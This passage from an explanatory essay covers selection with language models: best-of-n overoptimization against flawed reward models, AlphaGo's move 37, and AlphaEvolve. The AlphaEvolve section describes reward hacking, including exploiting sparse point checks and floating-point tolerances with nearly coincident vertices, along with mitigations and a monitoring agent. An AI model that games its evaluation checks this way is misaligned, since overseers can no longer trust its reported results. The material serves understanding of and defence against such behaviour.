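
Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* drafts with a language model and keeps the one that scores highest. It is the simplest real system that combines a humanlike generator with adjustable selection. Increasing *n* strengthens the selection without changing the model, so an experimenter can measure how selection strength alone affects the quality of the winning draft.

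### How far best-of-n moves the generator

Give each possible draft a rank *u*, the share of the generator's drafts that score lower. If drafts never tie, a single draft is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of *n* ranks below *u* only if all *n* drafts do, which has probability *u*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the winner's rank has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The KL divergence of the winner from a single draft is therefore

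$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

If drafts can tie, this is an upper bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) credits the bound to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh. Its value is 1.4 nats for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 12.8 for *n* = 1,000,000, so each tenfold increase in drafts adds only about 2.3 nats. The system would need about 2.7 trillion drafts to move as far as a filter that passes one draft in a trillion (27.6 nats).

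The formula is the same for every generator and scorer. It measures how strongly the system selects, but the winner's quality depends on what the top-scoring drafts are like.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of winners changed as *n* grew. Having people judge enough drafts would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold scorer*, and treated its ratings as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels from the gold scorer showing which draft in a pair was better. Then they drew drafts from a GPT-3-series model with 1.2 billion parameters, used one of the smaller reward models to pick the winner, and checked the winner's gold score.

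Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small scorer's own rating of the winners kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how soon the gain disappears. The peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If best-of-*n* quality peaked at *n* = 50 drafts, for example, it would return to its starting level only at about *n* = 340,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results up to *n* = 60,000. Quality also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning against the same scorers, but at much larger KL divergences.

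A more capable generator did not delay the fall in gold score. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the smaller one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the small scorer's ratings and the gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers compared only two generators, and both had similar training, so a generator that rarely produces what the scorer overrates might still help.

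Results for single prompts were much more erratic than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 drafts was "A sponge", the best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes. The pothole answer was still fluent English, so heavy selection had changed the content of the answer but not the generator's general style. The gold scorer rated the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge, which suggests that it too was a rather flawed substitute for human judgement.

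Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, a 4-billion-parameter generator and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons *M* in the small scorer's training data from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*). If the gain were proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

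They also prove a limit that applies even to a perfect scorer. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection that moves the generator by *K* nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2*K*). For *n* = 1,000, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations.

### When the largest errors win

Best-of-n sampling can still improve quality when the scorer is imperfect. Suppose the score is the true quality plus random noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings a fixed fraction of a point of quality on average. If noise and quality have equal variance, that fraction is one half, so average quality keeps rising as n grows, but half as fast as the score.

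The result changes if very large errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with *heavy tails*, where the chance of an error larger than *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. The paper considers accepting only drafts that score above a threshold, then raising that threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted drafts falls back to the average without selection. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

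These theorems cover thresholds and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but best-of-*n* works much like a threshold that one draft in *n* passes. The table below gives the winner's average quality in two cases, in standard deviations above the generator's average. Quality is normally distributed in both. In the first, the scorer's errors are normal with the same spread as quality. In the second, they have a heavy tail, with an error larger than *x* in one draft out of *x*<sup>3</sup> (for *x* above 1).

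| Drafts | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 0.04 |

With ten drafts, the two scorers' winners are indistinguishable in quality. Among a million drafts, the best quality is only about 5 standard deviations above average, but the largest heavy-tailed error is typically about 100. The draft with that error wins, even though it is otherwise ordinary.

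A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the generator's outputs have a heavy tail, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the generator. It only needs to produce an enormously overrated output on rare occasions. Capping the scores would prevent this.

Actual reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two, and the scores looked light-tailed on most of their tests, though one result on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. An optimizer searching for strings with extreme scores found only small increases. But their reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they doubt that this is true of real errors. Gao and colleagues suspect that their curves fell because the scorers became unreliable on drafts unlike those they were trained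 on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a scorer may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Even small errors of this kind can do harm, because they consistently favour the same sort of draft.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that the winner's average quality, if it has an upper limit, can change direction at most once as *n* grows. That leaves four possibilities:

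- Quality keeps improving.
- Quality improves and then declines, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.
- Quality declines from the start.
- Quality declines and then improves. This could happen if confident wrong answers got fairly high scores and only correct answers got the very highest.

A simple case shows how the generator affects the turning point. Suppose the scorer ranks drafts correctly except for a share ε, which are worthless but get the highest scores of all. Let every other draft's quality equal its rank, from 0 to 1. The winner's average quality is then

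$$\frac{n}{n+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}$$

which peaks at about *n* = 1/√ε. If one draft in 100 is worthless but overrated, quality peaks at 0.81 with about ten drafts and falls to 0.36 with 100. If the generator produces such drafts only once in a million, quality peaks at 0.998 with 1,000 drafts, and it takes a million drafts to bring it down to 0.37. The scorer makes the same kind of mistake in both cases, and a search with 100 drafts would be ruined in one and nearly perfect in the other.

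Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which estimates the turning point and stops there. It can adjust *n*, or it can adjust λ in *soft best-of-n*, a variant that picks one of the *n* drafts at random with probability proportional to exp(λ*r*), where *r* is the draft's score, so the highest-scoring draft isn't always chosen. They tested it on 800 prompts, with 12,600 drafts per prompt from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When quality rose and then fell, the method found a setting near the peak. When a scorer was wrong from the start, the best setting was no selection. Aminian and colleagues likewise found that softening the choice helps most when the scorer is poor.

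HedgeTune requires the true quality of some sample drafts, perhaps from a slower and more expensive judge. It can therefore help people use a cheap scorer safely when a better one exists, but it helps little if nobody can recognize the quality they want.

### Penalizing unfamiliar drafts

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method that works without true ratings. It trains a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features for each answer. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of answer and large for strange ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of it from each draft's score before choosing the winner. The method is *pessimistic* because it treats a high score for an unfamiliar draft as a probable mistake.

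The researchers tested it on questions with known answers, so their measure of true quality was whether the winner was correct. They drew up to 512 drafts from a model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by the accuracy at *n* = 512:

| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
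| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The most surprising results are in the last column, where the system ignores the scores and picks the draft that the small network predicts best. This did better than the scorer alone on all three tests and better than the combination on two, even though the network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. At least for this generator and scorer, a draft's similarity to the generator's usual output was a better guide to correctness than its score. However, a penalty on unfamiliar drafts also counts against a correct answer that looks nothing like the usual ones.

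### Errors on rare outputs and on common ones

Wahi compares two scorers on the five outputs from the earlier table. Scorer A, the one in that table, overrates the rare outputs d and e. Scorer B overrates output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the generator produces.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
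| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average quality is 0.31. With scorer A, best-of-*n* raises it to 0.68 at *n* = 8, because eight drafts usually include output c but not d or e. The average falls to 0.29 by *n* = 100, then approaches 0.10 as e is selected more often. With scorer B, the average drops to 0.18 at *n* = 2 and to about 0.001 at *n* = 10.

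Wahi compares best-of-*n* with simple stand-ins for two other ways of improving a system. To represent changes to a model's weights, he uses the exponential rule from the selection formula, with λ up to 20. To represent changes to a prompt, he uses a rule that can only shift probability towards the rarer outputs or towards the commoner ones, and only up to a fixed limit. At their strongest settings, the three methods give these results:

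| Method | Scorer A: quality and commonest output | Scorer B: quality and commonest output |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4,096 drafts | 0.10, e (nearly always) | 0.00, a (nearly always) |
| Exponential rule, λ = 20 | 0.40, d (47%) | 0.09, a (89%) |
| Limited prompt change | 0.60, c (47%) | 0.04, a (92%) |

The prompt rule looks safest with scorer A only because its limit stops it before e becomes common. The same limit gives almost no protection against an error on an output that is already common. With scorer B, the exponential rule does slightly better than best-of-*n* because it takes into account the size of score differences, while best-of-*n* uses only the ranking. Output a beats c by only 0.05, so c keeps 11% of the probability under the exponential rule, whereas best-of-*n* always picks a over c.

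A scorer can be wrong about every output without affecting the selection. If it adds the same constant to every true rating, the ranking is unchanged and best-of-*n* picks exactly the drafts a perfect scorer would pick. The exponential rule is also unaffected, because adding a constant multiplies every weight by the same factor.

KL divergence limits the overrating only loosely. Wahi notes that if the scorer's errors span a range of width *M*, moving *D* nats from the generator can increase the average overrating by at most *M*√(*D*/2). For the best of ten drafts, this bound is 0.84*M*. From *n* = 20 onwards it is larger than *M* and therefore uninformative, since the increase can never exceed *M* anyway.

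Wahi's paper offers a framework for comparing methods and reports no new experiments with language models. The five outputs are invented, and he doesn't claim that real prompts or real training follow his simple rules. He cites a case from his earlier work in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task. Such a prompt applies the same vocabulary to every later input, whereas best-of-*n* selects afresh each time.

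Wahi keeps the generator fixed, but it is easy to change it in his example. Suppose a more careful generator produces d and e a hundred times less often and a correspondingly more often. With scorer A, the average quality of the winner is then:

| Drafts | Original generator | Careful generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

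The careful generator reaches a higher peak and needs about a hundred times as many drafts to fall as far. It doesn't help with scorer B, because that scorer scores the most common output wrongly, and the highest-scoring of ten drafts is still almost always output a. The result of best-of-*n* therefore depends on the generator, the scorer's errors and *n*. From the scorer alone, one could predict only the limit as *n* grows, which is output e with scorer A and output a with scorer B. With the careful generator and scorer A, the result is still far from that limit at 1,000 drafts.

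## AlphaGo's move 37: a network trained on human games inside a search

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program developed by the AI company DeepMind, played a move in the board game Go that hardly any person would have played. It chose the move using a search with a humanlike generator. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Best-of-*n* sampling scores only complete drafts, but AlphaGo also scored unfinished games and used those scores to decide which moves to examine next.

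### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can try every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. Its *policy network* gives each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it to predict people's moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the person's move 57% of the time.

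The researchers then trained a copy of this network further by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues think this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on the single best one. They used the copy's games to train a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. The finished program therefore relied on human games to propose moves, but much of its criterion for choosing among them came from games between machines.

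AlphaGo explores possible continuations by running many simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to a new position, evaluates that position, and adds the result to a running average for every move along the way. The evaluation combines the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end. At each step, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest total of

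$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P*(*a*) is its prior probability from the policy network, and *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried it. The constant *c* was 5 in AlphaGo's first professional match. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the highest *N*(*a*).

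The second term is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play. A move's first visit halves its bonus, and 99 visits cut it to a hundredth. The square root grows with the total number of simulations, so the bonus of a neglected move slowly rises until the search tries it.

### How a rare move overtakes a common one

Suppose only two moves are worth considering. The policy network gives move A a prior of 0.3 and move B a prior of 1 in 10,000. Move A wins 55% of the time, for an average result of 0.1, and move B wins 60% of the time, for an average of 0.2. The search has to find these averages, and it starts every untried move at 0, the value of an even game.

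| Visits to A | Visits to B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.027 |
| 45,800 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 45,800 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
| 45,800 | 45,900 | 0.110 | 0.200 |

After about 3,000 visits to A, the two bonuses are equal, but A still scores higher because its average is better. B gets its first visit after about 45,800 visits to A. From then on, B's average alone exceeds A's average and bonus combined, so every simulation goes to B, which becomes the most visited move after about 91,600 simulations. If B had been a losing move with an average of −0.2, the search would not have tried it again until about 1.45 million simulations.

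A later version of the program ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, B would take the lead after 23 seconds. With a prior of one in a million, B would get its first visit only after about 400 million simulations, which would take more than a day. With unlimited simulations, the prior doesn't affect which move the search chooses, but within the time allowed for a game, a low prior can still prevent the search from choosing a good move.

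Real searches are more complicated than this example, because the averages change as the program looks further ahead, and AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities. But scoring unfinished games still helps a search find improbable plans. If a plan needs two moves that each have a prior of 1 in 10,000, independent sampling would produce the pair about once in 100 million draws. In the example, once simulations concentrate on B, finding a second rare move might take only another 46,000 or so simulations. This works only if the first move scores well before the search has found the second.

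### The game against Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it played a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. Shoulder hits were familiar, but players normally use them nearer the edge of the board. According to Google Arts & Culture, one match commentator said "I think we're seeing an original move" and checked his screens for a mistake. A participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that commentators first suspected a misclick, then called the move bad, and finally came to approve of it. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, according to Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017).

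AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one. In its account of the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". The account doesn't explain the calculation, but a network trained to predict human moves would give that kind of estimate. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of the program as merely a machine until this move convinced him that it was creative.

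A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable for a Go move than it sounds. If 200 legal moves each had that probability, a person would play one of them about once in 50 turns, though most would be mistakes, whereas move 37 was good. Lee also played a move that Google rated equally unlikely, move 78 of the fourth game, and won. AlphaGo used the same network to predict its opponent's replies, so its search would have been slow to examine a reply with such a low prior, which may be part of why it lost.

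Bailey's title raises the possibility that move 37 was an accident of one network. But AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would first have exchanged a pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move. That is only one position, but it suggests that the move depended more on what wins at Go than on the quirks of AlphaGo's generator.

Most of AlphaGo's play was much more conventional. Baker and Fan (2017) write in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that the program usually followed modern *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in the corners, because it had trained on human games.

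### Learning without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random play and learned only by playing against itself. Training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had visited most, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. Later searches therefore started with better proposals and a better criterion.

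To keep the early proposals from limiting the search, the researchers mixed random noise into the priors for the first move of each simulation, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. On an empty board, the noise adds about 0.0007 to each move's prior on average, or seven times the probability Google gave for move 37.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed features, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

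The researchers made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. They tested the networks on professional games that none of them had trained on:

| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional's move predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

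The human-trained network was better at predicting moves and at first played better, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. According to these figures, the self-play networks also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, although the paper's text states the reverse.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that a network that had never trained on a human game chose the professional's move 49% of the time. Some moves look human because they are good, so selection for winning can produce them without a humanlike generator. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several human joseki during training, then came to favour previously unknown variations. But it learned in a different order from people. It mastered ladders (capturing sequences that can run across the whole board) only much later in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

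### A delay, and a better search

AlphaGo's human prior delayed a move that humans were unlikely to play, but did not prevent it. This agrees with the limit reading, but the generator mattered a great deal at the strength of search AlphaGo used. In the 2016 experiments, Silver and colleagues replaced the policy network with a simpler predictor based on local patterns of stones. With five seconds per move, the program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, fell from 2,890 to 2,077. By the usual Elo formula, the full program would win about 99% of games against the weaker one. Both searches had the same goal, so the strong reading fails here as well.

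### Why nobody needed to fear the move

The rules of Go determine who has won, and AlphaGo's developers wanted it only to win. The value network's estimate of a position can be wrong, but the researchers trained the network on the results of finished games, which the rules score without error. A strange move that keeps leading to wins is therefore a good move, whether or not anyone understands it. When best-of-*n* uses a flawed scorer, however, a strange draft may get a very high score just because of an error in the scorer.

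Even a search that measures its criterion accurately can be unsafe if the criterion leaves out something important, as distance did in the burning-building story. But winning covers nearly everything people want from a Go program, and AlphaGo can make only legal moves, so the worst it can do is lose a game. When the criterion is this exact, solutions unlike human ones are harmless and often valuable.

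Move 37 is therefore good evidence that a search can go beyond what its humanlike generator would usually propose, but it doesn't show how often unhuman solutions to other problems would be dangerous. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the move was a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Some of those problems have a reliable test for success. For those that don't, a surprising answer could be a discovery or an error in the scorer, and someone may have to act on it to find out which.

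### What people learned from the programs

Professionals soon began to copy AlphaGo. Baker and Fan describe its early invasion of the corner at the *3-3 point*, the intersection three lines from each edge. Players had long thought that this gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, but AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, so the opponent gained less. At least one professional had tried the new version in an official game by April 2017. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's variations. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* reports that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, opened a game against AlphaGo with a stone on the 3-3 point, which was rare among people but common in the program's play.

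Google's estimate for move 37 therefore reflects how people played at the time. When people adopt moves that a search discovered, they change what counts as humanlike, so a network trained on more recent games might give move 37 a much higher prior, and a search would then find it sooner.

There is also some experimental evidence that people can learn from these programs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a related program that taught itself chess, along with positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters took part, and all of them improved at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn. However, the sample was very small, and the concepts that people can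 learn may not be typical of everything the program uses.

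## AlphaEvolve: a language model inside an evolutionary loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by repeated selection, with a language model in place of random mutation. It uses general-purpose Gemini models and never changes their weights, so any improvement over a single answer from those models comes from scoring their programs, keeping some, and showing those to the models again.

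### How the loop works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The user marks the parts of the program that may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. The system then repeats five steps:

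1. It picks a *parent* program from a database of earlier ones, and a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions, to which the user can add equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as passages of old code with their replacements.
4. The system makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it.
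5. It adds the new program and its scores to the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps varied ones, so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, makes most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer but better ones.

In mathematics, the evolved programs usually search for an object instead of constructing it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and it may try millions of candidates. The language model proposes the search methods, and an ordinary numerical search produces the objects. Even if every method looks like something a programmer would write, it may find an object that nobody would have thought of.

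AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve reached the program that found faster methods through 15 successive mutations of a standard optimization program. Many of the changes were familiar machine learning techniques, such as adding random noise that fades over time. The evaluation function rounded every number in a proposed method to a whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right would fail.

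### Sixty-seven problems and one hint

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two. The team thinks AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

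AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest possible *Kakeya set*, a set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. In four dimensions, its construction was identical to a published one except in a three-dimensional slice, although the team had not given it the paper describing that construction. A generator trained on mathematicians' writing might well produce such a match. But the match may also arise because that construction suits the problem, just as some Go moves that look human are simply good moves.

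The team's experiment with *Nikodym sets* separates the generator from the criterion more clearly. Take a *q* × *q* grid in which lines wrap around according to the arithmetic of a finite field. A set of grid points is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose points, other than that point, all belong to the set. The goal is again to find a small set. When *q* is the square of a prime, mathematicians know of sets with about *q*<sup>2</sup> − *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve only found sets that left out a number of points proportional to *q* log *q*. The team then told it that a set of the smaller size was possible, without saying how to build one, and ran it again. It immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, and eventually found several that matched the known size.

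For *q* = 10,201, *q*<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1.03 million and *q* ln *q* is about 94,000, so the hint made the saving roughly ten times larger, ignoring constant factors. Both experiments used the same evaluation function. The sentence in the prompt changed only what the model proposed, yet it changed the result, which contradicts the strong reading of the claim.

More generally, the team found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that it kept the gist of the advice in the prompt while making the most of it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) describe a similar effect in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. It reached a previously published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one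 of three with a minimal prompt.

### Exploits in the checking code

An evaluation function is a proxy for the mathematician's question, and AlphaEvolve often found solutions that satisfied the function without answering the question. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Sometimes a condition had to hold everywhere, but the evaluation code checked it only at certain points. For example, if a function must be positive and the code tests it at 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between two of them will pass.

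Tao gave another example on his blog in November 2025. The team wanted a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Because computers store most numbers only approximately, the code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices almost on top of one another, so the code counted unequal distances as equal.

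To see why this works, suppose each corner of a triangle is really four vertices within a billionth of a unit of one another. From any vertex, the four at another corner are equally far away, to within about a billionth. A checker that ignores differences below a millionth will accept all twelve vertices. Tao's remedy is to use either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range that must contain the true value. With interval arithmetic, the checker then scores the worst case in that range. He adds that making a checker safe from exploits takes considerable human effort.

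Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve's users about three kinds of reward hacking:

- If the score is a weighted sum, the search may raise one part and ignore the others. Google suggests lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs.
- If breaking a rule only costs points, the search may break it. This pays whenever the gain in score exceeds the penalty, so Google suggests a much larger penalty. If the problem persists, users should write in the prompt that such solutions are invalid regardless of score.
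- The search may find inputs that make the evaluation function return a falsely high score, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. Google suggests fixing the random seeds and checking the winners on data that the search never used.

Google also advises users to keep the scoring code in a file the model can't see, to reject programs that use certain commands, and to be suspicious of any program that finishes within microseconds, since it probably contains a memorized answer. Most of these measures change the selection criterion, but the sentence about invalid solutions influences the generator instead.

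An undetected exploit does more damage in an evolutionary loop than in best-of-*n* sampling, where it spoils only one answer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program with an inflated score can become the parent of many others until the whole population uses the same trick. In the paper's system, Vesper, a second AI agent reads each program that passes evaluation, and any program it flags as a hack can't become a parent. This catches only the exploits the second agent recognizes.

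Designing a good criterion can be the largest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The team that included Tao, however, needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem.

### Would a programmer know these tricks?

The known exploits are fairly familiar to people. Programmers learn early that comparing rounded numbers is risky, and testers try degenerate shapes and values between the usual test points. Google tells users to forbid commands such as those that read files, run hidden code or inspect other parts of a program, and people have used all of these to cheat automatic graders. The model's training data probably include many discussions of such tricks.

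Blind variation finds similar tricks without any of this knowledge, as when Sims's simulated creatures gained speed from numerical errors. Such exploits depend mainly on a gap in the checking code, and various generators can find them. A mathematician who knew the trick would be unlikely to offer a colleague twelve nearly coincident points as an answer to the polygon problem, because they would know that it would not be a solution in the intended sense.

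Training on human text teaches a model the trick, but also gives it many examples of people who would decline to use it. To find out which has more influence, researchers could measure how often the model proposes an exploit before any selection. As with best-of-*n*, small searches are fairly safe if the model rarely proposes exploits, but an evolutionary loop that finds one can build on it.

### How selection accumulates

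Best-of-*n* sampling moves slowly away from the generator, and one best-of-10,000 draw moves at most 8.2 nats. A loop can use the same 10,000 samples to move much further. Suppose that in each round a model proposes 100 edits to the current program, and the system keeps the best one and starts the next round from the result. Compare this with the same chain of edits run without selection, in which the model makes one edit per round and the system always keeps it. If *p* is the distribution over chains without selection and *q* is the distribution with it, the distances from each round add up. For *T* rounds of best-of-*n*,

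$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\text{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\big]\;\le\;T\left(\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* and *q<sub>t</sub>* are the distributions of the edit in round *t*, given the edits before it. The table shows several ways to use 10,000 samples.

| Rounds | Edits per round | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8.2 nats |
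| 10 | 1,000 | 59 nats |
| 100 | 100 | 361.5 nats |
| 2,000 | 5 | 1,619 nats |

Eight rounds of 100 edits each could shift the results as far as a filter that passes one candidate in a trillion. If very hard tasks require that much selection, a loop can achieve it using 800 samples, which supports the practical reading.

The loop's advantage is easiest to see when a solution needs several separate improvements. Suppose it needs six, and the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of proposing each one in any given try. A single draft would contain all six about once in a trillion tries. If each improvement raises the score by itself, the loop can keep each one as it appears and collect all six in about 245 tries on average. If they have to come in a fixed order, it takes about 600. If the score rises only when all six are present, the loop can't select for partial progress and has to wait for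 a draft that contains them all.

The same condition applies to exploits. If a score improves a little whenever two distances become more nearly equal, a search can bring the vertices of a polygon together gradually, without having to find the whole exploit in one step.

These distances are upper bounds. Edits that tie in score reduce the distance in each round, and so does any rule that sometimes keeps a lower-scoring program for variety. The bound also covers the entire chain of edits, but users care about the final program. Different chains can lead to the same program, so the distribution of final programs may have moved much less.

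In practice, the chain of edits from the starting program to the best one is short. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems, each with 100 iterations, for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. The median chain had six edits in mathematics and four in competitive programming, and most of the other edits led nowhere. If a system spread 100 edits evenly over six rounds and kept the best each time, it would move at most about 11 nats, which is more than the 3.6 for the best of 100 independent drafts but far less than hundreds of nats.

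In the median run, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also chose 36 points where a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never reproduced the program, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score. The prompt and its examples made a good score likely, and many different programs could achieve one.

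### How much the loop adds

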